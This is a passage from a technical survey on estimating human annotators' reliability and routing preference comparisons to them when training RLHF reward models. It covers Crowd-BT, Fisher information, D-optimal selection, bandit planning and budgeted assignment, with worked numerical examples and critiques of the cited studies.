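An annotator with η = 0.5 is guessing, and one with η near 0 is reliably wrong, so the model reverses their answers. The algorithm alternates between improving the item scores with the annotator qualities held fixed and improving the qualities with the scores held fixed. Because the same item appears in many pairs, the scores connect the answers of annotators who never judged the same pair, which reduces the need for overlap.

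Unlike β, η caps accuracy. An annotator with η = 0.9 is right at most 90% of the time, however large the reward gap. The parameter therefore accounts for careless mistakes on easy pairs, which the β formula leaves out.

The starting guess can determine the result. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who gave 4,000 answers about 100 items, and measured the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly.

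| Average η | All annotators treated alike | Crowd-BT, starting with everyone perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from 5 gold pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, most annotators are wrong more often than right. Without gold pairs, the algorithm cannot distinguish the true ranking from its reverse, and it returns the reverse. Five gold pairs per annotator are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy, but they are enough to show which of the two rankings is correct. The same error could occur in a subject where most people prefer a plausible wrong answer, so even a team that relies on agreement should include a few gold questions.

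Chen and colleagues also tried Crowd-BT on 12,728 real judgments of which of two texts was harder to read. It ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% when all annotators counted equally. A model that gave each annotator their own noise level, much like a separate β, reached 68.6%. The gains were small, perhaps because most of these annotators were good. The algorithm rated about half of the 624 annotators as perfect, which is hard to believe. Each gave only about 20 judgments, so this is the same small-sample problem as the physician's 100%.

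### Estimating β from how often annotators err

Freedman and colleagues show how to get β directly from choices. Take a pair of outputs with a reward gap of Δ, and let P be how often an annotator chooses the worse one. The choice formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Turning both sides upside down and subtracting 1 gives 1/P − 1 = exp(β × Δ). Taking logarithms gives

ln(1/P − 1) = β × Δ

A team can measure the left-hand side. If physicians choose the worse of two answers about drug doses 5% of the time, the estimate is ln(19), or about 2.9. If generalists choose it 27% of the time, the estimate is ln(2.7), or about 1.0.

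These numbers are products of β and the gap, and the gap is unknown. If it is 1, the physicians' β is 2.9 and the generalists' is 1.0. If it is 2, the values are 1.5 and 0.5. More data of this kind can't separate β from the gap, because doubling every β and halving every gap leaves every choice probability unchanged. The ratio of the two groups' β values can still be estimated, because both groups judged the same pair and the gap cancels. The physicians' β is about three times the generalists', whatever the gap is.

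The ratio is enough for a router to rank annotators within a subject, but not to compare one annotator's competence across subjects. A physician might score 2.9 on a medical pair and 1.0 on a legal pair because they know less about law than medicine, or because the two legal answers were closer in quality.

P is hard to measure with real people. Someone who sees the same pair 50 times will remember their first answer, so the 50 answers give little more information than one. The method is better suited to a group whose members each answer once, or to published error rates. Freedman and colleagues used such rates in a case study of vaccine trials, where the "annotators" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. Small samples also make the estimate unreliable. With one error in 20 answers it is 2.9, with two it is 2.2, and with none it is infinite.

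They tested the procedure on two simulated annotators, one with β = 1 and one with β = 0.01, who was practically guessing. After 1,000 random steps, they estimated both βs and rescaled them so that the larger equaled 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they describe as accurate. Its square root is about 0.25, a large typical error on a scale from 0 to 1. The error for the weaker annotator may be larger still, because rescaling makes the larger estimate exactly 1, so all the error falls on the other estimate whenever the order is right. If 0.061 is an average over both annotators, the weaker one's estimate was typically off by about 0.35.

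An error of this size is acceptable for telling a competent annotator from a guesser, which is all the simulation tested. It would be too large for choosing between annotators with βs of 0.7 and 0.9, and a router will have to make such choices far more often once a team has removed the guessers.

### Joint estimation with the reward model

The most demanding method estimates the annotators' βs while it trains the reward model. The algorithm looks for the reward scores and βs that together make the observed choices most probable. An annotator gets a high β if their choices follow the reward scores closely, and the scores depend most on the annotators with high βs. Dawid and Skene's method has the same circularity, but it estimates a list of true answers instead of a reward model. Training the βs with the reward model requires no gold questions, and annotators don't have to judge the same prompts,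 because the reward model can relate one prompt to another.

Liu and colleagues did this with PRISM. They took the first exchange of each conversation and treated the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one, which gave 42,306 comparisons. They then sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. Their reward model used a language model, Gemma-7b-it, to convert each answer into 3,072 numbers, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. They treated the estimated βs as fixed when choosing which comparisons to use for training.

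As before, the choices depend only on the product of β and reward, so the scale of β has to be fixed. Liu and colleagues set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. Fixing it for one group on one topic would have been enough, because all the groups and topics share one set of reward weights. Fixing the other 13 values amounts to assuming that all 14 groups are equally competent on the first topic.

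If that topic were medicine and the groups included physicians and lawyers, the estimates would rate the two groups as equally competent on the questions where they differ most. The error is probably mostly confined to that topic, because the groups' choices on the other 21 topics still show how they differ on those topics. A team could avoid the error by fixing only one value, or by using as its reference a topic on which a pilot found no differences between groups.

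Unlike gold questions, joint estimation can also make a weakness in the reward model look like a weakness in the annotator, because it measures how well the annotator's choices fit that model. If the 3,072 numbers don't capture whether a dose is correct, a physician who always picks the answer with the correct dose will seem to choose almost at random and will get a low β. This problem most affects annotators with the rarest knowledge. And because PRISM's participants were giving their own opinions, a group's low β may only mean that its members want different things from a chatbot than other participants do.

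### Too few answers

The PRISM data contain an average of about 137 comparisons for each of the 308 combinations of 14 groups and 22 topics. Liu and colleagues kept a fifth of the data for testing, which leaves about 110 comparisons per combination for training. Telling 80% accuracy from 90% takes about 200 gold questions, and a comparison without a known answer provides less information. Even if all 137 comparisons were gold questions, a team would miss a real ten-point difference about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in β can change which annotator their algorithm selects when the candidates are close, and that a team may need extra data to improve the estimates.

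A router makes the problem worse because it always picks the top scorer. If all 14 groups had a true accuracy of 80% on some topic and each answered 137 gold questions, the top-scoring group would score about 86% on average, by luck alone.

The usual remedy is pooling, which means estimating an annotator's competence in a subject partly from data on similar annotators and similar subjects. Sorting annotators into 14 groups is already a crude form of pooling. Merging the 22 topics into five would raise the average to about 600 comparisons per combination of group and topic, but the estimates would no longer distinguish between subjects within a merged topic.

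Partial pooling avoids fixed mergers. It takes a weighted average of an annotator's own score and the average for their group:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of questions the annotator has answered, and k is the variance of a single answer divided by the variance of true accuracy within the group. Suppose generalists average 75% on medical questions, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of seven points. Then k is 0.1875 / 0.0049, or about 38. A generalist who gets 18 of 20 right has a raw score of 90%, but w is only 0.34, so the pooled estimate is 80%. If their raw score is still 90% after 200 questions, w rises to 0.84 and the estimate to 88%.

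The system in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez, 2025) starts with a prior estimate of each trainer's reliability and updates it as feedback arrives, which makes the estimates steadier when feedback is scarce. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) lets an annotator's accuracy vary with the features of the question instead of using subject categories. An annotator's answers about heart drugs can then help predict their accuracy on blood pressure drugs.

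A model that pools across topics should include a term that lets a group do better on one topic than its general ability suggests, and should move that term toward zero unless the data support it. The simplest model omits this term. It gives each group one number for general ability and each topic one number for difficulty, and multiplies the two to get β. This requires only 35 free numbers for PRISM instead of about 300, but it ranks the groups in the same order on every topic, which rules out the differences that would justify routing.

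Pooling also underrates exceptional annotators. If a retired physician has signed up as a generalist and gets 19 of 20 medical questions right, the formula above estimates their accuracy at 82%. Grouping annotators by credentials before pooling would fix this, because the physician's score would move toward the average for physicians instead. When someone's credentials are unknown, a high raw score on a few questions is a reason to test them on more gold questions before the router relies on them or passes them over. The estimates also need occasional rechecking because, as Herde and colleagues note, annotators get tired and their performance can change over the course of a project.

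## Choosing the annotator for a single comparison

Once a team has estimated each annotator's β in each subject, it can send every comparison to the available annotator with the highest β in that subject, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman's algorithm did. This is the right rule for finding out which output is better, but it can work poorly for measuring how much better that output is.

### What mistakes reveal

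Suppose a physician who never errs compares two answers about headache tablets, and the first is slightly better. The physician picks the first, but would also pick it if the second recommended a fatal dose, so you can't tell the size of the gap from the choice. You can estimate it from the share of generalists with β = 1 who choose the worse answer, which is about 45% if the gap is 0.2 but only 5% if the gap is 3.

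Barnett and colleagues based a method of choosing annotators on this idea and found that a less competent annotator is often more informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an extreme case. One of two options is always better, but the gap between them could have any of a large number of sizes. Someone who never errs makes the same choice whatever the size. Someone who errs according to the choice formula has a different error rate for each size, so their exact error rate identifies the gap. Measuring an exact error rate takes a great many answers, though, and a single answer reveals far less.

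Barnett and colleagues also proved that a learner that asks about enough random pairs will eventually find the true reward function, provided every annotator's β is above zero and finite. The proof fails at both extremes because a guesser (β = 0) is equally likely to give either answer whatever the rewards are, and a perfect annotator (infinite β) gives identical answers under any two reward functions that rank the outputs the same way.

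### The selection rule

In their method, each output has a list of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible set of weights. It draws two outputs at random and then follows these steps:

1. For each annotator, use the choice formula and that annotator's β to calculate how likely each of the two possible answers is under every set of weights.
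2. Use Bayes' theorem to work out what the belief would become after each answer. Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it.
3. Score each updated belief by its expected distance from the true weights. The true weights are unknown, so average over the weights the learner considers possible.
4. Average the two scores, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
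5. Ask the annotator with the lowest expected error, and update the belief with the answer they actually give.

The learner repeats this with new pairs until its belief is narrow enough. Barnett and colleagues tried two scores, mean squared error and log loss. Log loss depends only on the probability that the belief gives to the true weights. They decided against volume removal, a common score in research on choosing questions. It measures how much of the belief an answer eliminates, and a higher β eliminates more even when the remaining belief is no more accurate.

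A small example shows how the rule can favor either annotator. The only unknown is the gap between two medical answers, and the learner considers two values of the gap equally likely. The table gives the variance of the learner's belief about the gap, which ranks the annotators in the same order as mean squared error.

| Possible gaps | Variance before asking | Expected variance after asking the physician (β = 3) | Expected variance after asking a generalist (β = 1) |
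|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better by 1, or worse by 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| First answer better by 1, or better by 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

In the second row, the physician will pick the first answer 95% of the time if the gap is 1 and 99.99% of the time if it is 3. The learner can predict the physician's choice almost perfectly, so it learns little from it. The generalist's chances, 73% and 95%, differ more, so the generalist's choice is more informative. But even that choice removes only 9% of the variance, compared with the 82% that the physician's removes in the first row, because a single comparison mostly shows which output is better rather than how much better it is.

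Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern with bell-shaped beliefs. A high β was best when the belief was wide or centered on zero, and a β around 1 was best for some narrow beliefs that were clearly on one side of zero.

### The restaurant experiment

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and a yes or no for vegan food. The true weights on these features lay between −10 and 10. The 21 simulated annotators had βs evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and the learner knew every β. There were 100 runs of 100 comparisons each, with new weights for each run.

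The rule had lower mean squared error and log loss than all three alternatives: always asking the annotator with the highest β, picking one at random, and always asking one with β = 1. The most informative β fell during a run. The learner first queried strong annotators to determine which restaurants were better, then weaker ones to determine by how much.

The result is less surprising given how large the rewards are. With these weights and features, the reward gap between two random restaurants has a standard deviation of about 30. At a gap of 30, an annotator with β = 0.2, the weakest in the pool apart from the guesser, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't support sending medical questions to annotators who get a quarter of them wrong.

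The scores also penalize errors in the overall scale of the weights, which may not matter. If every estimated weight were half its true value, the mean squared error could be large, but the restaurants would stay in the same order. A near-perfect annotator's answers to many different pairs can establish the weights relative to each other but not their overall scale, which probably explains some of the disadvantage of always asking the annotator with the highest β. Barnett and colleagues did not report whether their rule led to better recommendations.

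### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about the size of the gap. It depends on how quickly the probabilities of the two answers change as the gap changes. Let p be the chance that the annotator picks the better output. If the gap grows slightly, the logarithm of the probability of a right answer rises at a rate of β(1 − p), and that of a wrong answer falls at a rate of βp. The Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates:

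p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β² × p × (1 − p)

With n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(n × information).

A higher β increases the first factor, β², but pushes p toward 1, which shrinks p(1 − p) toward zero. For a fixed gap, the information peaks where β × gap × (2p − 1) = 2. This happens when β × gap is about 2.4, and the annotator is then right about 92% of the time.

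The table compares an annotator with β = 2.4 and one with β = 10, with their accuracies in brackets.

| Reward gap | Information at β = 2.4 | Information at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 (92%) | 0.005 (99.995%) |
| 0.1 | 1.4 (56%) | 19.7 (73%) |

At a gap of 1, the stronger annotator makes a mistake about once in 22,000 answers. After 100 correct answers from this annotator, the learner can rule out gaps below about 0.35 but can't tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 5. A hundred answers from the weaker annotator (β = 2.4) would locate the gap to within about 0.3. At a gap of 0.1, the stronger annotator makes enough mistakes to be informative and provides 14 times as much information as the weaker one, so close comparisons should go to the stronger annotator.

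The same pattern appears with the physician (β = 3), the AI judge (β = 2) and the generalists (β = 1) from the earlier example. On a medical pair with a gap of 0.2, the physician is the most informative. At a gap of 1, the physician and the AI judge are about equally informative. At a gap of 3, a generalist provides about 40 times as much information about the gap as the physician.

Liu and colleagues used this formula to prove that the annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative. In their method, the value of asking an annotator about a comparison is β²p(1 − p) multiplied by a term that depends only on the question. The best annotator for a given comparison is therefore the one with the largest β²p(1 − p), where p is calculated from the current reward estimates.

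Their theorem doesn't support their conclusion that legal questions should not go only to lawyers because people from other fields can offer valuable insights. In their model, a non-lawyer knows nothing that a lawyer doesn't, and is useful only because the rate of their mistakes depends on the gap. Their experiments don't settle the question either, because none of the methods they compared always asked the annotator with the highest β.

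Choosing an annotator by Fisher information also requires a rough estimate of the gap beforehand. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Either bar could be the closer one. A single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. When a learner has no estimate of which output is better, it should query the most competent annotator first.

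### When errors don't follow the formula

Mistakes can be used to estimate the gap only if they become rarer as the gap grows, at the rate the formula predicts. Two papers offer some evidence that mistakes become rarer, but neither shows how fast. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive more consistently when the gap was large, though an AI judge had estimated the gaps. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which compared AI-generated replies for dementia caregiving, agreement was highest on the easier comparisons.

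The rate matters because some mistakes don't depend on the gap. Suppose 10% of everyone's answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. At a gap of 1, the information from an annotator with β = 2.4 falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and from one with β = 10 it falls almost to zero. The stronger annotator now errs 5% of the time, only through carelessness. A learner that ignored carelessness would treat those errors as evidence of a small gap and estimate it at 0.3 instead of 1. For the same reason, a team can't make an expert more informative by randomly flipping some of their answers.

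Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose one of two answers about a child's fever gives the wrong dose, and the true gap is 3. If generalists miss the error and split evenly, the learner will estimate the gap as close to zero. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, but both can produce an even split. Here the selection rule gives some protection because it sends apparent ties to the strongest annotator, who would spot the wrong dose.

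It offers no such protection if the wrong answer sounds so confident that 95% of generalists prefer it. The learner will then infer a gap of 3 in the wrong direction. Once the learner is sure which answer is better, the rule will favor asking another generalist about the size of the gap, and the physician may never see the question.

Chan and colleagues measured how much harm this kind of misunderstanding can do. They simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a learner infer rewards from their behavior. A learner that treated the biases as random noise could end up with a less accurate belief than it started with, while one with a correct model of the bias sometimes learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

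*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) is more encouraging. It found that fitting β to real data improves reward learning even when people depart systematically from the formula. Fitting β helps with biases that weaken the link between rewards and choices, but it can't correct a consistent preference for the worse output, because no positive β produces one.

### When only the ranking matters

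If the learner only needs to know which output is better, a more competent annotator is always more informative. Xing measures the evidence in an answer by how far it moves the log odds toward the truth on average. This amount is β × gap × (2p − 1), which keeps rising with β. At a gap of 1, it is 2 for an annotator with β = 2.4 and 10 for one with β = 10.

Researchers disagree about whether the ranking is enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for a system that returns the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt, but when a model is being trained, an improvement on one prompt can come at the expense of another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 validation examples through a training run and found that 27% had a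 higher loss than at the start. To judge whether such trade-offs are worthwhile, a developer has to know how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from rankings alone.

But their argument doesn't favor weaker annotators, because they also doubt that error rates measure importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone may also prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The choice formula would assign both pairs the same gap. An annotator's mistakes show how easy a difference is to see, which can be very different from how much it matters.

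A simpler way to learn the size of the gap is to ask the annotators. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five people, who said how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other. The annotators reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model should have had some advantage because only it had trained on payment amounts, but the result shows that the amounts weren't just noise.

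Response times also provide information about the gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide, so larger gaps lead to faster decisions. In the simplest version, with choices coded as +1 and −1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. An annotator who never errs has an average choice of 1 however large the gap is, but their decision time still depends on its size. In the data on tilted bars, the average response took 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. Times for chatbot answers will be harder to interpret, because a long answer takes longer to read regardless of its quality.

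### Whom to ask in practice

For most comparisons, a team should ask the most competent annotator it can afford. The table shows how much information an annotator provides about a given gap, as a share of the maximum for that gap.

| Annotator's accuracy on the pair | Share of the maximum information |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9% |
| 75% | 52% |
| 85% | 87% |
| 92% | 100% |
| 95% | 94% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 11% |

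Replacing a specialist who is right 95% of the time with a weaker annotator would yield at most 7% more information, and the weaker annotator would be wrong more often. The possible gain is large only when the specialist is right at least 99% of the time. Few comparisons between good chatbots are likely to be that easy. Xing examined votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Even in the most lopsided pair, voters chose the favorite only about 86% of the time. That figure is an average over many prompts, so some individual comparisons will have been much easier.

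Cost is a better reason to give easy comparisons to generalists. At a gap of 3, a generalist is right 95% of the time, and the physician's extra five points of accuracy are rarely worth a specialist's fee. The physician's time is better used on close comparisons. If the team needs to know the size of the gap, it can ask the physician to rate how much better the chosen answer is.

The team also needs a way to catch comparisons that only look easy, because generalists who share a misconception will agree with one another. It can send the physician a random sample of the comparisons that the reward model predicts with high confidence. If the wrong answer is ranked higher in one in 20 of these, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

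## Planning questions and annotators under a budget

A team with money for 5,000 answers has to decide which comparisons to buy and from whom. Herde and colleagues define the ideal plan as the sequence of question-annotator pairings that minimizes the price of the answers plus the cost of the trained model's mistakes, within the budget. Nobody can compute this plan for a realistic project. With 10,000 candidate comparisons and 20 annotators, there are 200,000 possible pairings for the first answer alone, and the best second pairing depends on that answer. Most methods therefore pick the pairing that looks best now, collect the answer, update the reward model and repeat.

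### Scoring questions and annotators together

Liu and colleagues choose pairings with D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments. The learner is again uncertain about the weights that turn an output's features into a reward. With two weights, the plausible values form an ellipse around the current estimate. With more weights, they form an ellipsoid. The rule picks the pairing that should shrink the volume of this ellipsoid the most, which comes down to one score for each pairing:

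score = β²p(1 − p) × variance of the estimated reward gap

The first factor is the information formula for a single comparison. The second measures the uncertainty about the gap between these two outputs, given the answers so far. It equals zᵀH⁻¹z, where z is the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors and H is a matrix that sums the information from earlier answers.

Suppose the only features are accuracy and clarity, and the learner's estimates of their weights have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5. If two outputs differ only by one unit of accuracy, the variance of their gap is 0.01. If they differ only by one unit of clarity, it is 0.25. A physician's answer to the accuracy comparison might carry 0.4 units of information, and a generalist's answer to the clarity comparison only 0.2. Multiplying variance by information gives scores of 0.004 and 0.05, so the learner should ask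 the generalist about clarity. The physician's answer would be more informative, but the weight on accuracy is already well estimated.

Liu and colleagues prove that, as answers accumulate, the ellipsoid this rule gives approaches the smallest one that any choice of pairings could produce. The proof assumes that annotators follow the choice formula and that the learner knows every β.

Annotators work in parallel, so a team can't wait for each answer before it picks the next question. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that selects the 50 or 100 highest-scoring pairings at once. In their simulation, rounds of 100 cut the computing time from 1,001 seconds to 18, and the average error rose only from 1.25 to 1.35.

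The rule treats all answers as equally expensive and all annotators as always available. A team can account for differences in price by dividing each score by the annotator's fee. Limits on annotators' time are harder to handle, because assigning one question to the physician leaves less time for others.

### Does choosing both help?

The simulation had five weights, five subjects and 10,000 candidate comparisons. Each of the 20 annotators had a separate β for each subject, drawn at random between 0 and 2. Each method collected 1,000 answers.

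| What the method chose | Average distance between estimated and true weights |
|---|---|
| Question and annotator | 1.25 |
| Question only | 1.48 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 |

Liu and colleagues call these figures mean squared errors, but they define them as the average distance, without squaring. Choosing the question helped more than choosing the annotator. Adding annotator selection to a method that already chose questions well reduced the error by another 16%.

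All four errors are large. The true weights are only 1.12 away from zero, so setting every weight to zero would have produced a smaller error than the joint method did. The comparisons were hard, with an average reward gap of about 0.26, at which an annotator with β = 1 is right 57% of the time. But badly scaled weights can still rank outputs well, and Liu and colleagues found that the joint method's final choices also lost the least reward.

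At gaps this small, the annotator with the highest β is nearly always the most informative. A router that sent each question to the best annotator in its subject would probably have chosen much the same annotators.

The second test had a budget of 5,000 answers and used the PRISM data and the βs that Liu and colleagues had estimated from it. Each resulting reward model then ranked the two to four responses that a PRISM participant had scored out of 100. The table gives the average human score of the responses each model ranked first.

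| What the method chose | Rounds of 50 | Rounds of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and annotator | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotator only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Question only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (random) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

On these data, choosing the annotator mattered more than choosing the question, whereas in the simulation the question mattered more. Choosing only the question was worse than choosing at random, possibly because the reward model had 3,072 weights and there were few answers to fit them. Under those conditions, a rule that selects uncertain comparisons may favor unusual ones that reveal little about typical ones.

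The differences between methods are also small. Most are about as large as the 0.57 points by which the random method's score rose from the first column to the second, even though the size of the rounds should not affect random choice. Annotator-only choice beat random choice in one column and lost in the other. Only the joint method came out ahead in both, by 1.03 and 0.51 points, and Liu and colleagues report that its leads are statistically significant.

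The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether the annotators' answers were PRISM participants' recorded choices or simulations based on the estimated βs. If they were simulations, the test assumes the βs are right.

The joint method did better on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. With rounds of 50, it picked the better answer in 91% of the easy chat comparisons, against 79% for random choice. Its lead was smaller on coding questions, at 56–63% against 53–58%, depending on the programming language.

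*ActiveUltraFeedback* (ICML 2026) offers better evidence for choosing questions. Its system generates several answers to each prompt with different language models, then uses estimates of each answer's quality, and of the uncertainty in those estimates, to choose which two answers to compare. It does not choose annotators. Models trained on the resulting data matched or beat those trained on conventionally built datasets, with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

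Two of the selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The information formula instead favors pairs of equally good outputs, since that is where p(1 − p) is largest for a given annotator. The two have different goals: the formula measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate the difference in quality, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* draws on findings that clear contrasts are good material for training a chatbot.

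### Deciding when to ask

These methods spend the whole budget, although some answers can't change a decision and so aren't worth their price.

Suppose a reward model gives a 70% chance that the first of two answers is better, and picking the better one is worth $10. If a generalist who is right 65% of the time prefers the second answer, the chance that the first is better falls only to 56%. The system would still pick the first, so asking one generalist is worth nothing. If the system asks three generalists and all of them prefer the second answer, the chance that the first is better falls to 27% and the system switches. Asking three therefore raises its accuracy from 70% to 75%, which is worth about 52 cents. Asking a physician who is right 95% of the time would raise its accuracy to 95%, which is worth $2.50.

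A system that looked only one answer ahead would never ask the first generalist, so the system has to plan several steps ahead. Freedman and colleagues built a method that does this for a problem they call the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines and learns from the payouts which is best. In the hidden version, each machine produces an item whose value the gambler receives but can't see. At every step, the gambler either pulls a lever or pays an annotator to compare two kinds of item.

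*A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2016) had earlier planned a labeling project in a similar way. Its system picks an annotator at each step, tracks how likely the labels are to be correct, and weighs the value of correct labels against their price. The hidden utility bandit adds the task the labels are for, so asking a question also means giving up a chance to do that task.

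Freedman and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability for every possible set of item values and every possible mix of items from each machine. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures for each option and chooses the one with the highest average reward, giving later rewards less weight.

### Recommending papers and testing vaccines

Their main experiment simulates a system that recommends conferences to a student. Each conference offers a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers, and the system doesn't know which kind is most useful to the student. Each day it either recommends one of three conferences or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. The system knows the professors' βs, which are 0, 0.01 and 50. The only downside of asking is that the system makes no recommendation that day.

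The system needs to know how much better one kind of paper is than another. In the researchers' example, one conference is the best choice if an application paper is worth 8 points, but another is best if it is worth 6, so ranking the three kinds isn't enough.

The algorithm earned more than all the alternatives and learned the most accurate values over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It recommended the best conference about twice as often as a system that picked conferences at random. When the researchers let it decide when to ask but assigned the professor at random, it usually failed to find the best conference. This effect is large, but two of the three professors were guessing or nearly so. Raising the professors' fees made the algorithm ask less often, find the best conference more slowly and earn slightly less.

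The main alternatives, meant to represent standard practice, explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the values once, and then stopped learning. With 100 or 200 steps, they found the best conference about as often as the new algorithm did but earned less reward along the way. However, they based their estimates on the professor with β = 0.01, who picks the better kind of paper only 52% of the time even when the gap is 8 points. Part of the new algorithm's lead may come from having better professors to ask, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of asking at the right time.

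In the second experiment, the vaccine trial, the annotators are medical tests and the machines are two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine. A symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62, and the more expensive tests are more accurate. The algorithm found the better vaccine with few tests. The alternatives with a fixed exploration phase also found it but spent too much on testing.

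A system that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than the algorithm. At these prices, testing didn't increase the reward enough to cover its price. It was worthwhile only because the researchers also wanted to know which vaccine worked, which the reward didn't include. A labeling team that will reuse its labels faces the same problem, because the system will ask too few questions unless the reward includes the labels' future value.

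The method works only on small problems because it has to track every possible combination of values. Both experiments had three kinds of item. Liu and colleagues' reward model has 3,072 weights, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ combinations. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximations for larger models but haven't tested them.

Their upper and lower bounds on the number of questions a system needs both contain mistakes. The upper bound falls as the required confidence rises, although greater confidence can't take fewer questions. The proof of the lower bound divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality.

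### When good annotators run out of time

Suppose a team has 100 medical and 100 legal comparisons, and two annotators who can each take 100.

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 95% | 90% |
| Annotator B | 85% | 60% |

The team can expect 95 + 60 = 155 right answers if A takes medicine, A's stronger subject, and B takes law, but 90 + 85 = 175 if they swap. A is better than B by 10 points in medicine and 30 in law, so an hour of A's time adds more in law, where A has what economists call a comparative advantage.

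A router that always picks the most competent annotator still available misses this. If comparisons in the two subjects arrive in random order, A will take the first 100, about half of them medical, and B will take the rest. The team gets about 165 right answers, the same as with random assignment.

The general version is a linear program. Let aᵢⱼ be the chance that annotator j is right on comparison i, let Mⱼ be the number of comparisons j has time for, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if j gets comparison i and 0 otherwise.

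Maximize Σ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all i and j, subject to:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every comparison (someone answers it)
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Mⱼ for every annotator (nobody exceeds their limit)
- 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1

The last line allows fractions, which makes the problem much easier to solve. A program of this form still has a best solution in whole numbers whenever the limits are whole numbers. Once a team has decided what a right answer is worth, it can include fees by subtracting them from the total.

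Solving the program also gives a penalty for using each annotator's time, and the router can then send each comparison to the annotator with the highest accuracy minus penalty. In the example, B's penalty is zero, and any penalty for A between 10 and 30 points produces the best split. With a 20-point penalty, A scores 75% on medicine against B's 85%, and 70% on law against B's 60%, so the router sends medicine to B and law to A.

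The prices also help with hiring. If A had time for only 60 comparisons and B could take the rest, A would judge only legal comparisons, and each extra comparison by A would add 0.3 right answers. If A had time for 150, A would have finished the legal comparisons, and an extra comparison would add only 0.1.

These totals weight correct medical and legal answers equally. If a correct medical answer were worth more than three times as much as a correct legal one, A should take the medical questions instead.

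*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) tested a simple algorithm that learned which image categories each worker was good at and assigned images accordingly, with a limit of 2,000 labels per worker. It needed 13% fewer labels to reach 75% accuracy. In the same project, prior information about workers' skills raised accuracy by 15% on pictures of dogs, where the categories are hard to tell apart, but made little difference on pictures of consumer goods.

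### How much adaptive assignment can save

Researchers studied how to assign tasks to annotators on crowdsourcing platforms long before RLHF. In active learning, an algorithm picks the most useful examples for a human to label. The usual theory assumed a single human who is never wrong, always answers and costs the same every time. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) dropped all of these assumptions and had the algorithm choose the example and the annotator together within a budget.

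*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* analyzes the case of one cheap annotator and one expensive expert. It proves that the cheap annotator can reduce the number of expert answers needed if the two agree on a constant fraction of the examples near the boundary between categories. These are the hard examples, so frequent agreement on easy ones doesn't guarantee a saving.

A less encouraging result comes from Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. They measure the quality of a crowd by

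q = average of (2p − 1)²

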